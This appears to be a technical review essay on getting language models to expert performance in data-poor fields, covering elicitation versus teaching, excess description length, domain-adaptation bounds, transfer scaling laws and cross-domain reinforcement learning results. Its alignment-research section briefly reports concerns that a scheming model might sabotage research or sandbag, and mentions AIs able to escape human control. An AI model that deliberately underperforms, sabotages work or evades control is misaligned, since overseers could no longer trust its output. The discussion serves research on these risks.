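# Transfer, synthetic data and domain-specific data for eliciting AI capabilities

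## Eliciting an ability, and the kinds of data that can do it

To get an AI model to do expert work, developers usually train it on many examples of that work or pay experts to judge its attempts. Some fields have few examples and few experts. Suppose a laboratory wants a language model to do research in a specialty that is about fifteen years old, with a few hundred good papers and perhaps a hundred people who can tell a sound new result from one that only looks sound. The laboratory can collect the papers and hire some of those people. It can also train the model in subjects with plenty of material, such as mathematics and programming, and rely on the improvement carrying over to the specialty, or have a model write the missing examples.

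The target domain here is the specialty, the field in which the laboratory wants good performance. Mathematics and programming are source domains, and transfer is any improvement in the target domain that comes from training in them. Synthetic data is training material that a model rather than a person has written or selected. How much of this the laboratory needs depends on what the model can already do.

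### How a model comes by its abilities

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, says that pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Developers sometimes continue this training on text from a single domain, which is called continued pretraining.

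In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and the answer they want, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. This carefully chosen dataset is far smaller than the pretraining corpus.

Reinforcement learning does not require an example answer for the model to imitate. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and the update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. When an automatic check exists, such as a known answer or a unit test for code, the score is a verifiable reward. Otherwise, it usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on human preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that because the attempts are the model's own, one of them may happen to use a strategy that no demonstration contains, and training can then reinforce it.

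### Eliciting and teaching

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through a better prompt, tools or a small amount of training, whereas teaching means giving it an ability it lacked. According to Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), if a model would do a task well on a different input or with a different prompt, that is good evidence that it was capable all along. Carlsmith would generally conclude the same if quite a small amount of training brings out the performance. Failing to find a prompt that works is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since nobody can try every prompt. Safety evaluators face the same difficulty when they try to set an upper bound on what a dangerous model could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how well elicitation works as "a messy empirical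 question", both for assessing risk and for getting useful safety work from models.

Several groups have tried to measure how small "quite a small amount" is. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters of a model, orders of magnitude fewer than the leanest standard methods use, and recovered up to half of the performance gap they were targeting. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest computer program that reaches a target score when given access to a model. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of their tasks, which covered mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. But with models fresh from pretraining, reaching the best scores typically took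 programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and short programs were enough only after the later training stages. So a base model may have an ability that a small intervention does not fully bring out.

Scores from before and after training do not settle which of the two has happened. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain, a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same poor score at the start, and training can raise both. Their measure uses the path between the two scores. Let ℓᵢ be the number of bits the model needs to encode the i-th training answer just before it trains on that answer (few bits if it expected the answer, many if the answer was a surprise), and let L be the average number of bits per answer that the finished model needs on new examples. Then

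EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

where EDL, the excess description length, is the amount of generally useful information that the model has taken in from n examples.

In a hypothetical example, two models each start at 3 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. One drops to 0.5 right after the first example, so its total is 502.5 bits, and subtracting 500 (1,000 examples at 0.5 bits each) leaves an EDL of 2.5 bits. The other improves steadily over the whole run, for a total of about 1,750 bits and an EDL of about 1,250. The two cases have identical starting and finishing scores, so those scores alone can't distinguish them.

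One example might do so much because the model can already produce several reasonable responses and only has to learn which one is wanted. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all defensible replies. Learning a subject made of many separate pieces takes more examples. If there are 100 concepts and examples arrive at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to see each concept at least once, and performance on the unseen ones stays poor until then. These are deliberately simple models of learning, but experiments point the same way. *Bits That Count* measured EDL across several model families on tasks from arithmetic and reading comprehension to multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in some cases a single training example.

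A model that learns to write "The answer is X" in the format required for grading will show a fast early gain, but that gain may not show whether the model can find X. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

### Why the line blurs

Some accounts base the distinction between eliciting and creating ability on the training method. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as eliciting and formatting ability more than adding it, and people often credit reinforcement learning with discovering new abilities. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, think this classification is wrong. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model can teach a weaker model behaviour it would never have produced, while much reinforcement learning only raises the probability of answers the model could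 already produce.

Their argument for the second half of that claim is short. Developers often penalise the model for drifting away from the base model during reinforcement learning. In that case the ideal end state gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability in the base model) × exp(R / β)

where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Say the right answer starts out a thousand times less likely than a common wrong one, earns 1 more unit of reward, and β is 0.1. The exponential multiplies its odds by about 22,000, and it ends up some 22 times more likely than the wrong answer. That would look like a new ability on any benchmark, though the base model could already produce the answer. An answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever the reward.

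Language models give nearly every string of words some tiny probability, so a good answer is almost never impossible. In practice, whether a model counts as having an ability depends on whether a good answer turns up within the number of attempts available. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a small puzzle world. The researchers trained tiny language models on games in which a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, switching tools is the better choice. When the training games included that switch once in 23 such decisions, nine of ten reinforcement learning runs with small batches of attempts learned it. When they included it once in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs did. But when the researchers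 gave the once-in-232 models four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model from before reinforcement learning solved all 29. However, *KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of reinforcement learning, agents' best result over two attempts beat the base model's best over sixteen. This comparison is only suggestive, because a base model that fails in sixteen attempts might succeed in 64. Allowing many attempts can also overstate the base model's ability, because some correct answers to short-answer problems will be lucky guesses.

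*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) concludes that the question can't be answered without specifying the base model and the task. It proposes measuring, before training, whether the model's attempts ever include a complete solution, and whether the model can carry out each component skill when given the rest of the solution. If complete solutions do appear, reinforcement learning can amplify them. If the model has the skills but never combines them, it needs examples of the combination or partial credit along the way. If it lacks the skills themselves, it has to learn them first. In Qu's experiments on artificial tasks with three small models, reinforcement learning could fail completely even when a model had mastered every component skill, if it never produced a full solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough to get learning started. Similarly, in a young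 research field, a model could be able to code, do statistics and read papers, yet never produce a good project from start to finish.

### What each kind of data supplies, and what it costs

Transfer mainly supplies skills, such as working through a long argument, checking a step or abandoning a dead end. It cannot supply facts that exist only in the target domain, and there is no obvious reason for it to supply that domain's sense of what good work is. It is attractive because it takes no time from the field's experts. Carlsmith thinks developers may well end up automating hard-to-judge work this way, by training on tasks with crisp numerical scores until the general ability carries over. On that account, though, they may first have to build considerably more powerful and general models, with a greater danger of scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

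Synthetic data is a cheap way to get many training examples in a chosen format. Data from a stronger model can also teach knowledge that the model being trained lacks, but a model that generates its own training data needs another source of new information, such as a checker that rejects wrong answers. Synthetic data is now routinely used. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) had a middle stage of training on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), including 898 million from one new synthetic mathematics dataset and 1.1 billion of synthetic instruction data. The *International AI Safety Report* cites synthetic data as one reason why the later stages of training, which have needed a great deal of human labour, now need less.

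Human work from the target domain contains the field's knowledge and shows what finished work looks like, but a laboratory can buy more of it only as fast as people can produce it. Law and medicine have many practitioners who could write examples for a model, but in a specialty with a hundred competent people, writing them takes time away from research.

Expert grading supplies a standard of quality for work that has no objective test. Software can be run to see whether it works, but no such check tells a good financial analysis from a bad one. According to 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), roughly "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write tests for such work. On one project at Mercor, a company that sells training data, workers composed questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and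 then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, while AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed rates of $24 to $300 for law, medicine and finance experts on 4 December 2026, depending on the platform.

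Grading is also limited to the attempts the model makes, no matter how much money is spent on it. If none of those attempts is any good, as with the hammer that no run tried often enough, even a perfect grader has nothing to reward.

### Alignment research as the sharpest case

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith wants AI to take over much of it, because otherwise, he fears, automated work on making AI more capable will outpace a small number of slow human safety researchers. The goal in the essay is an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith then supposes that some AI is capable of this, and asks why its developers might still fail to get it to do the work.

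One reason is that a scheming model might sabotage its research or sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Carlsmith also lists causes that don't require the model to have ill intent. Developers may be unable to evaluate the research well enough. They may not put in the dull, task-specific effort that automation usually takes. Or they may lack data, because alignment is a young field with few examples of the work they want and few experts who can give feedback.

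Scarce data and poor evaluation are separate problems, though they often occur together. A new programming language has almost no existing code, but a compiler and tests can grade any number of attempts. Philosophy has more than two thousand years of text, but philosophers still disagree about which conclusions are right. Good evaluation can partly make up for missing data, because a reliable grader lets a model generate and filter its own examples. Some alignment research lacks both data and good evaluation. The field has few experts, and they disagree about which existing work is good, so hiring more of them would not by itself produce an agreed standard. Carlsmith considers the data shortage especially pressing for alignment compared with other safety uses of AI. He offers no specific remedy beyond finding a way around it, and adds that the barrier "could prove more fundamental".

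The shortage matters less if a model already has the ability to do alignment research and only needs to be shown what is wanted. In that case, the elicitation experiments suggest that a young field's few examples could help a great deal. Carlsmith expects AIs powerful enough to escape human control to be capable of top-level alignment research, partly because they would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. But a handful of examples may not be enough to steer a capable model to do the work. The tasks in the elicitation experiments mostly had answers that a researcher could mark right or wrong, or at least score by a settled procedure. Good research judgement may be more like the subject with a hundred concepts, most of which a few examples would not cover.

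So it is an open question whether transfer, with or without synthetic data, can bring a model to expert level in a field with few examples and few graders. A laboratory that succeeded would still have to work out what standards of skill, effort and honesty the model must meet before anyone relies on work that nobody can fully check.

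## Measuring how much target-domain data transfer replaces

A laboratory choosing between more training in mathematics and more examples from specialists needs to know how many specialist examples the mathematics training would replace. Researchers have approached this question with a theorem from 2010 that bounds the error of a rule learned in one domain and applied in another. They have also used an equation, fitted to experiments in 2021, that expresses the benefit of transfer as an equivalent amount of target-domain data.

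### A limit on the error after transfer

The theorem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter. A company has a large collection of emails that its current users have marked as spam or not spam, and it wants to filter the mail of a new user who has marked nothing. The current users' mail is the source domain and the new user's mail is the target domain. Each domain consists of a distribution of inputs (which emails arrive) and a labelling rule (which of them count as spam). For any filter h that the company might train, and leaving out a correction for finite samples,

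target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of the current users' emails that h gets wrong, which the company can measure.

The divergence d measures how much the current users' emails differ from the new user's, and estimating it takes no labels. It is based on how often two filters of the kind the company is considering disagree with each other. This rate may differ between the current users' mail and the new user's, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of filters. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues approximate d by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the divergence is small.

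λ is the lowest sum of error rates on the two domains that any single filter can achieve. If λ is small, one filter can work well on both.

The proof compares h with the best joint filter, h*. On the new user's mail, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the new mail than on the old mail, where they can only disagree if one of them is wrong. Adding these up shows that the target error is at most the source error plus ½d plus λ. If these are 2%, 5% and 3%, the target error is at most 10%.

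Nobody can estimate λ without labelled target data. Suppose the new user gets exactly the same kinds of email as everyone else, so that d is zero, and the filter makes no mistakes on the current users' mail. If the new user agrees with the others about what spam is, λ is 0 and the filter is perfect. If the new user wants exactly the messages that the others call spam, λ is 1 and the filter is wrong every time. The company would have the same emails and source labels in both cases. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017), which derives a related bound, states of its version of this term that without target labels "we cannot control or estimate it".

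*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with the distance between the two domains' labelling rules, partly because λ is usually intractable to compute. But measuring that distance also requires target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes work on estimating λ when some target labels are available. So a few expert judgements from the target domain are useful for checking whether transfer can work, even if they aren't used in training. A later section covers the harder problem of validating a training proxy without any such judgements.

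A large λ is a more serious problem than a large d. Since λ is the smallest combined source and target error that any rule can achieve, a rule's target error is at least λ minus its source error. With a λ of 0.3, a rule that is perfect in the source domain is wrong at least 30% of the time in the target domain. A large d only removes the guarantee, and the rule may still transfer well. The laboratory can measure how different the young specialty's papers look from mathematics papers, but it needs specialists to determine whether the standards that work in mathematics are right for the specialty. A correct proof of a stated problem is a success in mathematics, but a correct result in the specialty might be worthless because it answers the wrong question.

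Ben-David and colleagues also considered a learner that has a few target labels and minimises a weighted average of its source and target errors. In their sentiment classification experiments, intermediate weights did better than using only source data, only target data or an equal weighting of all examples. However, their theory covers only binary classification, and it gives an upper bound on error rather than the amount of target data that transfer replaces.

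### Effective data transferred

For an amount of data, the standard reference is Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained language models to predict Python code. Some models started from scratch and others had first learned to predict English text. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to predict unseen Python equally well. They call this extra amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it closely followed

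D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and word position. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, roughly the length of a short novel, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 19,000 gives 142 million characters, or about 475 times the amount of Python in the training data. The table repeats the calculation with ten times more Python, and then with a model ten times larger.

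| Case | Python used (D_F) | Parameters (N) | Data transferred (D_T) | D_T ÷ D_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300,000 | 40 million | 142 million | 475 |
| Ten times more Python | 3 million | 40 million | 215 million | 72 |
| Model ten times larger | 300,000 | 400 million | 342 million | 1,140 |

These figures are rough. For the starting case, Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 directly from their training curves, twice what the fitted equation gives.

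Transfer is worth most relative to the target data when that data is scarce and the model is large. A tenfold increase in model size raises D_T about as much as a hundredfold increase in Python. More Python is still worth collecting. Going from 300,000 to 3 million characters raises D_T by 73 million, or about 27 for each character added. Because the equation multiplies its terms, adding target data increases what pretraining contributes, in addition to what the new data contributes directly.

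The source domain matters too. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the starting case this gives about 545 million characters, nearly four times as much as pretraining on text alone. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a bigger effect for large models with very little Python, and they concluded that training on Python itself was much better than training on other languages. With plenty of Python, their smallest pretrained models ended up worse than models trained from scratch. They named this effect ossification because the pretrained weights seemed unable to adapt.

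There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to a current model. The experiments date from 2021, and the researchers had to extrapolate by two orders of magnitude in model size to estimate results for GPT-3, a model from 2020. They tested transfer only to Python, and did not know whether the results would hold for supervised or reinforcement learning. They also measured prediction loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A model could become good at predicting the wording of research papers without being able to do the research. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on whether loss predicts task performance, and found a close linear fit in only 39% of cases.

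### What later laws change

One thing the 2021 equation leaves out is the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned 15 checkpoints of one 2.8-billion-parameter model on five datasets and fitted

loss = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the number of fine-tuning data points, and E is the loss that no training can remove. (The exponents are not those of the earlier equation.) As p grows without limit, the first term vanishes, but G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, remains. After that, only target data can reduce the loss.

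The gap ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia about a fictional world. According to Barnett's fits, with unlimited pretraining, going from 100 to 1,000 data points would lower the loss by 0.36 on the encyclopedia and by less than 0.02 on the mathematics. This makes sense because even unlimited general text would not contain the biography of a newly invented person. A small gap does not always mean that pretraining transfers well. The genome of a house cat had a gap of only 0.55, which Barnett attributes to the genome having little structure to learn.

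Newer laws separate the sources. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 experiments on multilingual training with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In their law,

effective data = target data + τ₁ · (data from source 1) + τ₂ · (data from source 2) + … + τ_other · (everything else)

with a discount on any data that the model sees repeatedly. Giving the main source languages their own weights raised the share of variation that the law explained, on language mixtures it had not been fitted to, from 66% to 82%. How much one language helped another was also a poor guide to the reverse: across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions was −0.11. If this holds outside languages, evidence that a specialty's papers improve a model's mathematics would not show that mathematics helps with the specialty.

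*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion from more than 2,000 runs that mixed scarce target text with abundant general text. A law that treated all tokens as interchangeable predicted the target loss worse than guessing its average every time. Mixing also let a model reuse scarce data 15 to 20 times before more repetition stopped helping, compared with a common rule of thumb of about four times when training on that data alone. However, the smallest target sets in these experiments had 10 million tokens, and a few hundred papers probably come to a few million.

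Both laws add the contributions of source and target data, whereas the 2021 law multiplies them. Hernandez and colleagues trained on the source first and then the target, while the newer experiments mostly mixed the two, so the extra benefit from each additional character of Python may be specific to the 2021 procedure.

The timing of target data in training affects how much it helps. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared saving domain data for fine-tuning with also mixing it into pretraining from the start, using 300 million tokens each of music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. Early mixing reached the same loss with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens for music, 1.56 times fewer for proofs and 1.4 times fewer for chemistry, which is the closest of the three to ordinary web text. It lowered the loss by at most 2%. When the domain dataset was small, introducing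 it later in pretraining worked better.

In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy as well as loss. They trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, with and without English mixed in, and estimated how much extra Arabic the English was worth. Judged by loss on Arabic text, it was worth two to three times the Arabic they had. Judged by accuracy on school science questions in Arabic, it was worth two to 13 times. They attribute the difference to knowledge that the English supplies and the Arabic text lacks, which loss on similar Arabic text doesn't capture. These multipliers are far below the hundreds in the Python example, but the Arabic corpus was also far larger, and under the 2021 law the ratio falls as target data grows. The upper figure needs some caution because, with the standard settings, the largest bilingual model scored about 37% where guessing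 would score 25%, and near chance a gain of a few points can correspond to a lot of data.

Source data can also be synthetic. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short warm-up on up to 20 million tokens of abstract, rule-generated data could replace a much larger amount of ordinary text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that synthetic data helped when added to a small amount of natural language, but the benefit shrank as the amount of natural language grew. It also found that, with a fixed compute budget, repeating 100 million tokens of real text beat every synthetic curriculum. Effective data transferred would not reveal this because it doesn't count the compute used in pretraining.

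*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) proves, for a simple linear model, that well-tuned transfer learns as fast as any method could whenever the source and target datasets together allow faster learning than either one alone. In this setting, the best way to train on the source does not depend on the target, so one source model could serve many fields. It is much less certain whether this holds for large language models.

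### Gains that only look like transfer

All these estimates start from an improvement in the target domain, but a model can improve on a target benchmark for reasons unrelated to transfer.

A model that improves after training may have learned the answer format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, as described earlier, but that is difficult when the answer is a whole document. *How2Everything* (2026) faced this problem because it used a language model to grade how-to instructions. It tested whether format explained the gains by applying the same reinforcement learning to earlier and later checkpoints of one model, since a weak checkpoint should be able to learn a format about as well as a strong one. The gains grew substantially at later checkpoints. It also trained on restricted sets of topics, since gains from format should spread equally to all topics. It concluded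 that format did not explain the improvement. The topic test is less useful in a study of transfer, because a real general skill would also spread across topics.

Target data may also be hidden in the pretraining text. Hernandez and colleagues worried that their English text contained some Python, because their larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of that text. They therefore added a known 0.3% of Python. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the effect was transfer. Barnett used the invented encyclopedia, along with mathematics papers and a statistics textbook that appeared after the pretraining corpus was assembled. The corpus cannot contain copies of those papers or that textbook, but it may contain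 older documents with similar content.

Finally, the test questions may have leaked into the training data. Some Qwen models improved on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, after reinforcement learning with spurious rewards, which do not depend on whether the answer is right. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traced this mainly to test problems the models had memorised. On a new, clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise found little or no improvement on the newer LiveMathBench, and no sign of memorisation in two other model families, LLaMA and OLMo.

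This matters for the reinforcement-learning results in the next section. If training with meaningless rewards can bring out memorised answers, training in an unrelated source domain might too, and the gain would look like transfer. One possible control is to train a second copy of the model on the same source tasks with random rewards, and to count only the improvement beyond that copy's. Correct rewards might still bring out more memorised answers than random ones, so target problems newer than the model's training data are a better test.

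## Transfer from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Much of the recent progress in model reasoning has come from reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade, mostly in mathematics and programming. A laboratory in a new specialty would like this training to help there too. Several groups have trained models in one field and tested them in others, with conflicting results. Knowing exactly what the reward measures helps explain the conflict.

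### How an automatic check trains a model

Take a competition problem whose answer is known to be 42. The model writes eight solutions. A program extracts the final answer from each, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, each solution then gets a score relative to the others:

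advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right solutions get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The update makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and a cap keeps any single update small. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

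The program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches 42 by a bad argument gets the same reward as a sound proof. Other fields need different checks. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, matched answers by rule for mathematics, logic puzzles and questions about tables. They ran code against test cases and used a small model to judge whether free-form science answers agreed with the reference. Some checks are noisier than others. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, point out that a buggy program can pass a limited set of tests.

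A check can also be a program written for one problem. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) removed one condition from each of a set of true theorems, which often makes the theorem false. The model had to propose a counterexample, and a short program tested whether it met the remaining conditions and made the conclusion false. A human audit of 177 of these automatic decisions agreed with 97.7% of them.

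The same experiment shows how much the design of the reward can matter outside the training task. Zouak and colleagues compared a reward for the outcome alone with one that gave partial credit. On the training task, models trained with either reward found valid counterexamples about 50% of the time. But when shown true theorems, the outcome-only model recognised 65% of them as true and the partial-credit model only 34%.

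### When there is no answer key

No program can check a piece of travel advice or a plan for a school science project against a key. Developers then use a reward model, which they fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a number, and in the usual method

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The reward model then replaces the answer check, scoring each attempt by the model being trained.

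A reward model can score responses to any prompt it can handle, without a reference answer. It can also distinguish between imperfect attempts, whereas an answer check gives every wrong solution a zero. But the score only predicts what human judges would like. If they tend to approve of a certain kind of mistake, training will reinforce it.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Most comparisons between the two approaches change both the prompts and the reward, so they can't show which one causes a difference. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) changed them separately. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and used 5,000 prompts and the same optimiser. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering) or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from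 either an answer check or a reward model that was not given a reference answer.

The table gives scores in per cent. MATH500 and the harder AIME are mathematics tests, and HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another language model compares the tested model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins.

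| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
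| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training did almost as well as mathematics training on MATH500, though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training did slightly better on AIME. Transfer from mathematics to chat was much weaker. Mathematics training with an answer check raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, less than half the score chat training reached. Changing only the reward on the mathematics prompts added 4.4 points, because answers to a competition problem differ little except in whether they are correct. The same change added 12.7 points on the web questions, which leave more room for better and worse explanations.

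More checkable data did not close the gap. Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained by checking its answers to about 230,000 web questions, 46 times as many prompts. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

Several checks support the main result. With Qwen3-8B-Base, chat training scored 81.0 on MATH500, against 82.4 for mathematics training, and 63.6 on AlpacaEval, against 35.6. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the two the same way, with chat training at 21.9 and mathematics training at 8.9. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0% after chat training, while formatting errors fell from 1.8% to 0.8%, so most of the improvement came from better reasoning.

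Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode some of what makes an answer correct, so the result doesn't show that chat prompts alone teach mathematics. The reward model's makers trained it on a large collection of human preferences, and that information reaches the new model through the scores. The chat run therefore relied on a large amount of human judgement, even though it used only 5,000 prompts. A young specialty would need a reward model that could already score its answers accurately, or one that it could train with very few judges.

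### Transfer among mathematics, code and puzzles

Other studies used only automatic checks and compared more source domains. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers had already fine-tuned the instruct version to follow instructions. Each run used mathematics, code or logic puzzles, with 2,400 to 12,000 problems per dataset.

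Training on puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth improved mathematics performance, raising the base model's MATH500 score from 56.4 to 68.4 and the instruct model's from 69.0 to 73.2. Training on code lowered the base model's score to 50.8 but raised the instruct model's to 72.0. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to format, because code training made the base model's output so rigid that the grader sometimes could not find the answer.

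In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of more than 100 programs that each generate unlimited problems and check the answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter instruct model on one category at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic added 9.1 points on graph problems. Some training slightly lowered scores in other categories. Algebra training lowered the score on ARC, a test of finding the rule behind a visual pattern, by 2.3 points, and logic training lowered the games score by 0.8 points.

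In this study, training on games soon stopped improving the model's reward on games, yet it added 21.8 points in algebra. The model had learned little about playing games, so the algebra gain probably came from something more general, such as working step by step or presenting answers in the library's expected format. The game and algebra tasks come from the same library, which makes a shared format more likely. Even training on the library's own mathematics tasks produced uneven gains on established tests. The Qwen model improved by 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark and 0.5 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while a Llama model of similar size improved by 1.1 and 0.5.

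Judging solutions is a separate skill from producing them, and it matters for research. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to pick the correct solution out of several candidates. Training on mathematical solutions raised its accuracy on code from 34.7% to 36.5%, nearly as high as the 36.8% from training on code. Training on code raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 48.8% to 57.1%, compared with 65.0% from training on mathematics, but did not improve its accuracy on a harder mathematics contest. They think code is a weaker training source because unit tests are noisy and programs can go wrong in more ways.

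Cheng and colleagues made the widest comparison, across six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output without running it) and tables. They trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time, and on all 18,000 together. Training on other domains readily improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the training included examples from the same domain. Training on the mixture worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

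The difference can be large. On Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, Cheng and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% after training that included such puzzles. Three models of the same size that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1.0% or less.

### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

Unlike those tests, *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers professional work in which facts and interpretation matter more than a chain of deductions. Its 16 benchmarks include law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. The paper compared 18 publicly available models with their versions before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in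 mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on the professional and factual tests.

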